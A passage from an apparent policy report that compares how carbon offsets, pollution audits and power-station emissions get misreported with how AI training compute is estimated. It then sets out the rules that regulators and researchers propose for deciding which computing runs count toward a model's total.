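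The verifiers didn't stop this. When the projects began, one auditing firm confirmed documents stating that both sites had already been destroying some of their HFC-23. In 2011 another firm, Bureau Veritas, confirmed revised documents stating that neither had. It also approved monitoring data in which a site burned more HFC-23 than it generated, and in which leaks were negative. Some claims were also hard to reconcile with Russia's national emissions inventory. The inventory put the country's SF6 emissions at 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects started, but two of the projects together claimed to have prevented 93 to 199 tonnes a year. Unless emissions would have soared without the projects, the inventory or the claims must be wrong.

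The CDM shows a similar pattern. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The CDM's board later tightened the method, but most plants never used the new version because demand for their credits had dried up. A study by the research institute RFF, as described by Carbon Pulse, is more favourable to the scheme as a whole. It found that some plants had raised production during the years that set their baselines and so received too many credits, while others received too few, and that the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the scheme issued roughly the right number of credits overall, but anyone who bought credits from a plant with an inflated baseline still got less than they paid for.

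### Auditors who worked for the factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit of what they release into air and water. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, takes samples and reports the results to the factory and the state regulator. Standard equipment can measure all the pollutants. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 and included safeguards. For example, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

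Many auditors charged too little to have been taking all the required samples. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and auditors and factories said that a report could be had for as little as 10,000. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000.

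The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these repeat visits but not when they would happen. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

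Near the end of the second year, the technicians also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings of the same pollutants at the same factories. For particulates in boiler smoke, the auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The technicians found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range.

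A cluster of readings just below a limit doesn't prove dishonesty. Factories may clean their smoke only as much as the law requires, or the regulator may have set the limit where most factories could meet it. But in either case, the technicians would have found the same cluster. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, which is consistent with many auditors inventing numbers. A reading just under the limit was easy to make up and unlikely to attract attention.

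Across all pollutants, about 56% of the technicians' readings under the old system met the legal standard, compared with about 84% of the auditors'. The new system cut this gap by 81%. It didn't end false reporting, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, where the technicians found 14%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where they were assigned at random, received fixed pay, and no longer had the factory as their customer. The result therefore can't be due entirely to better auditors signing up for the new system.

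The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator penalized most harshly. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely high readings at factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

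Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They suspect that some would fail alone, and that higher fees, for example, would achieve little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Some evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. That comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at once.

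The trial bears directly on offsets because the study lists carbon-offset verification among the markets in which the client chooses and pays the auditor. This client-pays problem exists whether or not the underlying quantity can be measured. In Gujarat, the harm occurred before any instrument was used, when auditors skipped taking samples.

### False coal samples in China

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power generation. It sets a limit on emissions per unit of electricity, and a company whose plants exceed the limit has to buy allowances. Companies can therefore save money by reporting lower emissions. Ignoring the small amount of carbon that doesn't burn, a coal plant can calculate its emissions as

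tonnes of carbon dioxide = energy in the coal × carbon per unit of energy × 44/12

A plant can calculate the energy in its coal from the coal's weight and heating value, but it needs laboratory tests to find the carbon content. Under the early rules, a company that didn't submit a coal sample each month had to use a standard value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. S&P Global (2022) reports that this value was high, and that some companies falsified samples or reports to avoid using it.

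In an invented example, a large power station burns coal containing 50 million gigajoules of energy in a year. The coal holds 0.027 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, so the station's true emissions are about 4.95 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. With the standard value, it would have to report about 6.15 million tonnes, or 24% more. A company that had thrown away its samples would face a bill for 1.2 million tonnes it never emitted, unless someone could supply substitute samples.

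Metering didn't stop some firms from gaming emissions reports, according to China's environment ministry. The ministry sent out 31 teams in late 2021 to check companies' reports and named four service firms in March 2022. *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) describes the findings. One firm in Beijing, Zhongtan Nengtou, knew that some clients hadn't kept their samples from 2019 and 2020 and suggested that they provide fake ones. Other clients had handed over their coal in a single batch, and the firm issued separate monthly reports with altered receipt and testing dates. A laboratory in Liaoning province also issued monthly reports for companies that hadn't supplied monthly samples. According to S&P Global, the ministry said that the laboratory's poor internal controls made it hard to tell whether its results were genuine.

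The other two firms, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, were supposed to check the data. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms falsifying carbon data*, the ministry accused both of writing "distorted and inaccurate conclusions". The employees who signed SinoCarbon's verification reports hadn't taken part in the work. Qingdao Xinuo's staff walked around the sites and took photographs but didn't examine the key documents. They also claimed to have checked coal-testing records that didn't exist. SinoCarbon blamed quarantine rules for its lapses and said that clients had deceived it with false documents. Even if that is true, its reports gave readers an assurance that its checks didn't support.

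The laboratories may have correctly analysed the coal they received, but their results are useless if the coal came from somewhere else or another month. The ministry lowered the standard value in June 2022, which reduced the incentive to fake a sample but also made it cheaper not to take one.

### How American power stations report sulphur dioxide

The United States faced the same choice about missing data in its Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. A station must surrender one allowance for every ton it emits. The program needs no baseline because this rule applies to all of a station's emissions, regardless of what it would have emitted otherwise.

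The federal monitoring rules require coal-burning units to measure the gas in the chimney. One instrument records the concentration of sulphur dioxide, another records how fast the gas is flowing, and a computer multiplies the two to get hourly emissions. The operator tests the concentration monitor every day with gases of known strength. Once or twice a year, a testing crew takes measurements in the same chimney. If the monitor reads systematically lower than the crew's instruments, the operator has to scale up later readings, but the rules don't allow scaling them down if it reads high. Every quarter the operator sends the hourly data electronically to the Environmental Protection Agency, which can check them for gaps and inconsistencies.

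Monitors still break down, and an operator might switch one off to hide high emissions. The rules therefore specify what the station must report when a reading is missing. The substitute value depends on how reliable the monitor has been over the past 8,760 operating hours (one full year) and on how long the gap lasts. The table gives the standard rules for sulphur dioxide concentration.

| Hours with valid readings | Short gap | Longer gap |
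|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the unit could potentially produce | Same |

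A station with an excellent record could still hide a brief spike this way, because the average of the hours on either side would be lower than the spike. It couldn't do so often, because about 440 missing hours in a year would use up the 5% margin and make every later gap more expensive.

Like the Chinese rule that went wrong, the American rule replaces missing data with an unfavourable number. But the American penalty starts small and grows with the amount of missing data, so an honest operator with an occasional fault has little to fear. The Chinese value applied in full as soon as a company missed a monthly sample. Faking is also harder in the American system. A company can put last March's date on coal it samples today, but it can't go back and sample last March's smoke. To invent a month of chimney data, it would have to produce hundreds of hourly values that agreed with the plant's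 electricity output, its fuel and its calibration records.

The American system still has conflicts of interest, because the station owns the monitor and usually hires the testing crew, just as a Gujarat factory hires its auditor. The system relies on making a false record difficult to maintain, which works best when the quantity being measured leaves several independent traces.

### Did metered projects earn better credits?

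*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) lets us compare metered and unmetered offsets. It combined evaluations of projects that had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then, and estimated the share of real reductions for each type of project. About 812 million of the 972 million credits probably didn't represent real reductions.

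| Project type | Main quantity recorded | Real share of credits | Projects behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | Gas destroyed | 68% | Two under the CDM, two in Russia |
| Avoided deforestation | Cleared land | 25% | 48 |
| SF6 destruction | Gas destroyed | 16% | Two in Russia |
| Efficient cookstoves | Mostly surveys of stove and fuel use | 11% | 52 |
| Wind power in China | Electricity generated | No significant reduction found | 1,494 |
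| Forest management in the US | Carbon in trees | No significant reduction found | 106 |

HFC-23 does far better than avoided deforestation, but SF6, the other metered gas, does worse. All of the SF6 and part of the HFC-23 came from the same two Russian sites, under the same crediting scheme. The evaluators attribute the gap between the two gases to how much the plants increased their waste generation. The increases were moderate for HFC-23, but SF6 waste generation reached up to 85 times the default values of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

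The over-crediting formula from the first section helps explain why HFC-23 projects could do so well despite the gaming. An incinerator destroys nearly all the gas that reaches it, so doubling the baseline only doubles the credits. The same error inflates credits far more in a forest project that prevents little clearing. Destruction projects therefore have an advantage that comes from their effectiveness rather than from metering. SF6 projects lost that advantage because their baseline was several times too high.

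Wind power shows the limits of metering even more clearly. Power companies have good reason to meter the electricity they buy, so there is rarely much doubt about how much a wind farm has generated, but the meter can't show whether the farm needed the credits. The evaluation behind the table found no significant evidence that Chinese wind farms with CDM funding had been less financially viable than those without it. Probst and colleagues take this to mean that none of these wind farms' credits represented real emissions reductions, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a failure to find a difference.

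The best evidence for metering comes from cookstoves, because they allow a comparison within one type of project. Developers hand out stoves that burn less wood and claim credits for the wood saved. Most crediting methods rely on occasional surveys, in which people may give the answers they think the developer wants. Some also use efficiency ratings measured in laboratories rather than in homes. In a randomised trial in India, 40% of the households that received a new stove kept using the old one as well, and the researchers found no significant saving in firewood. A method from the Gold Standard, another crediting program, instead meters stove or fuel use directly, and it had the lowest risk of over-crediting among the five methods compared in one study. The study did not determine whether households would have bought better stoves anyway.

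The percentages in the table aren't strictly comparable. The waste-gas studies looked for inflated baselines, the Chinese wind study looked only at additionality, and the cookstove estimates mostly concern stove and fuel use. The HFC-23 figure is also uncertain because it covers only two of the CDM's 19 HFC-23 projects, the only ones that had periods without credits to serve as a comparison. The other 17 may have been better or worse. Schneider, who wrote or co-wrote both waste-gas studies, is also one of the paper's authors, so the HFC-23 and SF6 rows don't independently confirm the earlier findings.

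The avoided-deforestation figure is higher than the 6% to 15% in the previous section largely because it includes the more favourable estimates by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, who put the real share at 42%. For the 26 projects that both they and West's teams studied, the two sets of estimates average 14.5%. By that figure, avoided deforestation does about as poorly as SF6 destruction. The table includes too few metered types, and its studies differ too much, to establish that metered offsets are better as a class.

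### What a reading can settle

An accurate meter can show that an incinerator burned 300 tonnes of gas, and a sceptic with access to the records can check the number. This is an improvement on a survey of cooking habits, and the cookstove methods suggest that metering reduces errors. But the meter can't show whether the operator generated half of the gas to earn credits. Preventing that takes a rule, such as a cap on the waste rate, and the Russian plants show how quickly behaviour can change once the rule is gone.

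The reliability of a reading also depends on how it gets from the instrument to the regulator. In China the problem lay in the sample before the laboratory tested it, while auditors in Gujarat were paid by the plants they inspected. More precise equipment would have fixed neither problem. In Gujarat, a second reading by someone with no stake in the result exposed false reports and made later ones more accurate.

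Like the American power station's emissions, a plain compute total needs no baseline. An AI developer near a legal threshold would usually gain from a lower number, so readings just below the limit, as in Gujarat, are more of a concern than the Russian trick of generating more. A figure slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP could mean that the developer stopped training early or that it left some of its chips out of the count, and a regulator would need independent evidence to tell which.

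## How accurately can training compute be measured?

A regulator can't judge whether a reported compute total just under a legal threshold is false without knowing how much honest estimates of the same training run can differ.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes the two standard methods. It was published by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models. The hardware method starts from the chips, and the parameter method starts from the model's size and the amount of training data. Meta published the inputs for both when it released the language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so anyone can calculate its training compute both ways.

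### Starting from the chips

The hardware method is the formula from the first section, chips × peak speed × time × utilisation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, says that the company trained the model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta gives the time as 30.84 million chip-hours, which would keep all 16,384 chips busy for about 78 days. According to NVIDIA, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Meta's engineers measured a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training, and 41% with all 16,384 chips working on texts of ordinary length. At 41%, the total is

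30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is probably a little high, because the chips weren't doing useful training for all of those hours. During one 54-day period, 419 unexpected faults, mostly caused by hardware, interrupted the run. Meta says just over 90% of the time was spent on useful training. If the chip-hours include the lost time but the utilisation figure doesn't account for it, the total falls to about 4.1 × 10²⁵.

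### Starting from the model

The parameter method needs no information about chips. Its formula is

compute = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in training. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one.

The 6 comes from counting the operations needed to process one token. In the forward pass, the computer uses the token to predict the next one. Most parameters sit in grids of numbers called matrices, and a layer with the matrix *W* turns its input *x* into *Wx*. The computer multiplies each parameter by one input number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2*N* for the whole model.

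In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each layer, it combines the incoming error signal with *x* to find out how to change each parameter in *W*, and with *W* to produce the error signal for the layer before. Each of these two calculations again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4*N* operations per token. Together the two passes take 6*N* operations per token.

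The same derivation covers some unusual cases, such as when a developer freezes part of a model and trains only the rest. The computer doesn't need to work out changes to the frozen parameters, so Erben and colleagues count 4 operations for each one instead of 6.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

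The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same text. Attention requires operations that don't depend on the number of parameters, and the number of these operations per token rises with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result with a detailed count that includes attention. The detailed count is 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, so the formula's result is about 6% too low.

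Meta's published design is detailed enough to check this. In each layer, comparing a token with one other token takes about two operations for every unit of the model's width, and using the result takes two more. The backward pass doubles that cost, as before, which gives

attention per token ≈ 12 × layers × width × text length

The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For texts of 8,192 tokens, the formula adds 8% to the basic 6*N. But a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so an engineer who leaves out the unused half of the comparisons would add just 4%. About 800 billion of the tokens came from a stage that lengthened the texts step by step to 131,072 tokens. At that length, attention adds two-thirds to the computation per token, even with only half the comparisons counted. If the whole stage had run at that length, the total would be about 4.07 × 10²⁵ counting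 half the comparisons, almost the same as the study's detailed count, and about 4.35 × 10²⁵ counting all of them.

| Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Hardware method, with a default utilisation of 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameter method, simple formula | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Parameter method, detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware method, 41% utilisation, less 10% for lost time | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
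| NVIDIA's count for one 8,192-token text, scaled up to all tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware method, 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

The highest figure in the table is less than 1.4 times the lowest, and all are far above the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the choice of method makes no legal difference for this model.

### How closely do the methods agree for other models?

Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates that Epoch AI had made with both methods, for models whose developers had disclosed enough detail. On average the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The two sets of estimates were closely correlated, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit).

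The ratios behind the average are probably spread unevenly. In the study's worked example, the higher estimate is 1.4 times the lower one. If all 23 ratios put the higher estimate on top, none can be below 1, yet one standard deviation below the average would be 0.72. In that case, most of the ratios must be fairly close to 1, with a few large disagreements widening the spread. The R² is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. If one method always gave exactly 1.4 times the other, the fit would be perfect despite the bias. And when a sample ranges from small models to very large ones, R² can be high even if the two estimates for individual models differ by a factor of two. Sevilla and his co-authors found in earlier work that the methods usually agreed to within a factor of two, even when some inputs were guessed.

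There is a more basic reason to be cautious about the agreement. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the model's own arithmetic. NVIDIA's formula, for example, is

utilisation = (texts per step × operations per text) / (seconds per step × chips × peak speed)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels out the number of chips and the peak speed, leaving the number of texts multiplied by the operations per text, which is the parameter method again. A hardware estimate that uses the developer's reported utilisation therefore can't reveal a mistake in the count of operations per token, though it is still useful for checking whether the developer's hours, speed and token count are consistent. The Llama estimates agree so well partly because of this overlap between the methods. An analyst could make a more independent check by taking utilisation from the chips' own activity counters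 or from similar training runs. If some of the 23 hardware estimates used reported utilisation, the average gap of 1.4 is smaller than it would be between two independent methods.

Part of the gap may come from what the two methods include rather than from error. The hardware method includes everything that ran on the chips, even work repeated after a fault, while the parameter method includes only the training that someone entered into the formula.

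Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18% of each, but it can't remove an error that both share. Using the mean can also determine whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. If the parameter method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware method gives 1.12 × 10²⁵, only the hardware estimate is above the European threshold, and the geometric mean, 9.5 × 10²⁴, is below it.

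Experts also disagree about which method to prefer. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, calls the parameter method more precise and often preferable, and treats the hardware method as suitable for a first screening. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation. It works for any training technique and doesn't require a developer to disclose the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies tend to guard more closely than their chip use. With the parameter method, however, a developer can estimate compute before training begins without having to predict utilisation. Neither method gives the exact number of operations, because compilers and chip instructions affect what the hardware executes.

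### Where judgement enters

*Utilisation* is often a guess. According to Epoch AI, large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, and its analysts fill the many gaps by looking at comparable models from the same period. When they analysed the growth of training compute, they had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20% to 60%, which would put Llama 3.1 405B anywhere from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a threefold spread from this input alone. Sevilla and colleagues recommended a default of 30% for language models in 2022, but several developers have done better. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5% for an earlier Meta model with 65 billion parameters. Utilisation also varies within a run. Meta's engineers saw speed change by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down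 in the midday heat.

The number format determines which peak speed to use in the estimate. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits typically doubles the chip's speed. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one. An analyst who knows only the chip-hours and picks the wrong format will be off by a factor of two, unless their guess at utilisation happens to offset the error.

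Epoch AI's estimate for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, shows how much an analyst may have to fill in. The developer said only that training took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². Both estimates are far below any legal threshold, so the difference between them has no legal effect.

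The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, even though an 8-bit operation is less work for the chip than a 16-bit one, because the number of operations matters more to a model's abilities than their precision. Erben and colleagues agree, and note that a model trained in 32 bits performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design whose parameters take up a single bit each. They suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16 for such models, but they got that figure by dividing 6 by a 38-fold saving in energy, so it reflects the energy the operations use rather than their number.

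Even when the number format is known, engineers use more than one peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports an average speed of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. That is 56% of NVIDIA's official peak, but 70% of the 794.5 trillion that an engineering handbook gives as the most the chip can achieve in practice. Each percentage is correct for its own peak, but a reader who applied the 70% to the official peak would overstate the total compute by about a quarter.

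*Recomputation* makes chips do more computation than the model requires. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers can discard some and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the computation per token rises by a third, from 6*N* to 8*N*. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* quotes a formula for training time from Megatron-LM, a widely used software package, that has an 8 where the standard formula has a 6.

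Hardware utilisation normally includes recomputed operations, while model utilisation leaves them out. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and a model utilisation of 46.2%. Training compute calculated from the first figure would be 25% higher than from the second. The Frontier Model Forum would leave recomputation out, since it saves memory without making the model more capable, but a regulator has to say which version it wants. The choice hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta's engineers freed enough memory to avoid recomputation on texts of 8,192 tokens.

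The easiest way to make a very large mistake is to miscount the parameters of a *sparse model*. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *N* should therefore include only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts them this way when it estimates the compute of 12 small models from their published parameter and token counts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. An outsider who counted all 600 billion parameters would get 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is 15 times too high and well above the threshold. The hardware method avoids this mistake because idle experts use no chip time, but it can go wrong in a similar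 way. Some chips can skip parameters that the developer has set to zero, and the analyst then has to use the chip's peak speed for that mode.

*Shared chips* are a problem only for the hardware method. If one chip trains a model in 16 bits while also answering users' questions in 8 bits, the usual utilisation reading doesn't distinguish between the two jobs. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smaller format, so that any error would overstate the total. They expect such cases to be rare in the largest training runs, which need nearly all of a chip's memory.

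The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations, such as ignoring minor steps in the calculation, if together they change the training compute total by less than 5%. Leaving attention out of the calculation for Llama 3.1 405B would slightly exceed that limit. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30%.

### Energy as a third measure

Electricity meters offer another way to estimate how much computing took place:

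energy = power per chip × chip-hours × overhead

The overhead factor covers everything else on the site, including ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Each of Meta's H100s could draw up to 700 watts, so 30.84 million chip-hours at full power would use about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. With an overhead factor of 1.5, chosen here for illustration, the whole site would have used about 32.4 million kilowatt-hours.

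A regulator would have to run the calculation in reverse, dividing the 32.4 million kilowatt-hours by the overhead factor and by 0.7 kilowatts to get 30.84 million chip-hours, then multiplying by the peak speed. The result, about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is roughly what the chips could have done with that energy if they had never waited for data. The actual total was a little over a third of this. Low electricity use can therefore cast doubt on a claim to have done a great deal of computing, but high use can't prove the claim, because chips also draw power while waiting for data or moving it.

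Calculating even the upper limit requires knowing the equipment. In the 8-bit format, the same chips with the same power limit could have done twice as many operations. Chips run below full power may also do more computing per kilowatt-hour than the data sheet implies. Newer chips raise the limit much further. *MLSYSIM* cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training OpenAI's GPT-3 on V100 chips. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so the simple formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as many operations but only 17 to 25 times as much energy, depending on the overhead.

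Converting energy use into emissions brings back the accounting problems of carbon markets. Meta reports that training the model caused 8,930 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by the location-based method, which uses the emissions of the local power grid, and zero by the market-based method, which gives credit for the company's contracts for clean electricity. Both figures are based on the same chip-hours and wattage.

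### How do these errors compare with forest credits?

Compute estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4, and usually by no more than a factor of two. Both gaps are much smaller than the 10.7-fold overstatement that Swinfield and colleagues found across their pooled forest projects. Only the careless treatment of a sparse model produced an error comparable to that of the forest credits, and anyone who knows the number of active parameters can correct it in a minute.

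Measurements of forests are about as accurate when they concern something observable. Swinfield and colleagues compared a European Union dataset with the developers' maps and found that the median rates of clearing inside the projects differed by a factor of 1.5, close to the average gap between the two compute methods. The much larger errors in the credits came from the baselines.

Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method for measuring training compute existed, but they didn't consider the details critical, because the compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error by a factor of 1.4 equals three months of growth. That reasoning is good enough for someone tracking the industry, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to make a decision about one model with a total between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵.

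The comparison with forests also makes compute measurements look more accurate than it should, because the two ratios measure different things. The forest ratio compares claims by people who earned money from exaggeration with outside estimates. The compute ratio compares two estimates of the same training run, mostly using numbers that developers chose to publish, for models whose developers were unusually open. Evaluators checked forest claims against independent evidence, but no one has yet done the same for compute totals that developers reported under legal pressure.

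The small error ranges therefore hold only if the developer reports its inputs honestly and everyone agrees on which computing to count. If a developer understates its tokens and its chip-hours by the same proportion, both methods will give the same false total. They will also agree if the developer reports the main training run correctly but leaves a second run out of both calculations.

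## Which computing runs count toward a model?

Before a company releases a model, it uses its chips for much more than the main training run. Researchers try out ideas on small models. Some large runs go wrong, and the company throws the results away. An older model may write part of the training data, and that model needed training too. Even if the company's logs recorded every one of these operations correctly, someone would still have to set an accounting boundary, a rule for which operations count toward the released model's total. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have set very different boundaries.

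### One set of records, many true totals

Suppose a developer keeps perfect records of the computing behind a new model:

| Activity | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, including fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Discarded versions of the model | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.55 × 10²⁵ |
| Experiments on smaller models | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.55 × 10²⁵ |
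| Training a teacher model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4.55 × 10²⁵ |

The developer could truthfully publish any of the running totals, as long as it said which runs the total included. The largest total is 4.8 times the smallest, while the two standard ways of measuring a single run typically differ by a factor of 1.4. For this model, the choice of which runs to count therefore affects the total far more than the choice of measurement method.

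The boundary also determines whether the model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The final run alone falls below the threshold, but adding any of the other four items puts the total above it. Three of the five rules below would count only the final run.

### Where five rules draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the computing used to train discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include any information from them. Its brief doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models.

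Erben and colleagues count a computation toward a model if it directly updated the final model's parameters, or if it created training inputs that depended on the model's state at the time. They exclude all other computing, including failed experiments and generating any synthetic data that another developer could reuse.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose the widest boundary. They would count all the computing a developer pays for while developing the final system, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. The main exceptions are that developers could leave out the computing behind resources that were already openly available and the computing for work done only to reduce risks to society.

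The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also start with a broad general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They then exclude several large items, such as training a teacher model and research that helped "only through lessons learnt by humans". The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission says the list of exceptions may change as the technology changes.

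California's law, SB 53, covers this much more briefly. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The law counts operations on both whole numbers and floating-point numbers, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to a whole-number format.

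| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | SB 53, as Orrick summarises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded training runs | Left out | Left out | Counted | Left out if they only taught people something | Not listed |
| Experiments | Left out by the same reasoning | Left out | Counted, with grey areas | Left out if they only taught people something | Not listed |
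| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Usually left out | Counted, unless the teacher was openly available | Left out | Not listed |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Left out if reusable | Counted, unless the data were openly available | Counted, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not listed |
| Fine-tuning | Not addressed directly | Counted | Counted, unless done only for safety | Counted | Counted |
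| Recomputation to save memory | Left out | No specific rule | Counted | Left out | Not listed |
| **Total for the invented model** | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.55 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

The totals are based on the assumptions that other models could reuse the synthetic data, that nothing in the list was openly available, and that the developer used no recomputation. They also leave out any item a rule doesn't mention, which may be wrong. If a regulator adopted the Forum's principles but also counted the two items the brief doesn't mention, the total would rise from 9.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.15 × 10²⁵. California's threshold is 10²⁶, so this model would fall below it even under the broadest rule.

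The Commission uses two boundaries. To decide whether a model is "general-purpose", a developer compares its training compute with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP and counts only the compute that directly contributed to parameter updates. To decide whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, the developer compares cumulative compute with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The invented model therefore has a training compute of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first purpose and 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the second. The first count is narrower so that small developers don't have to trace the origin of every dataset to learn that they are far below the higher threshold. Anyone who quotes "the model's training compute" has to say which count they mean.

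### Synthetic data

Synthetic data pushes the invented model over the European threshold and has caused some of the sharpest disagreement. Generating it involves only forward passes, in which a model produces text without learning. If the developer later trains a new model on that text, only the training changes the new model's parameters.

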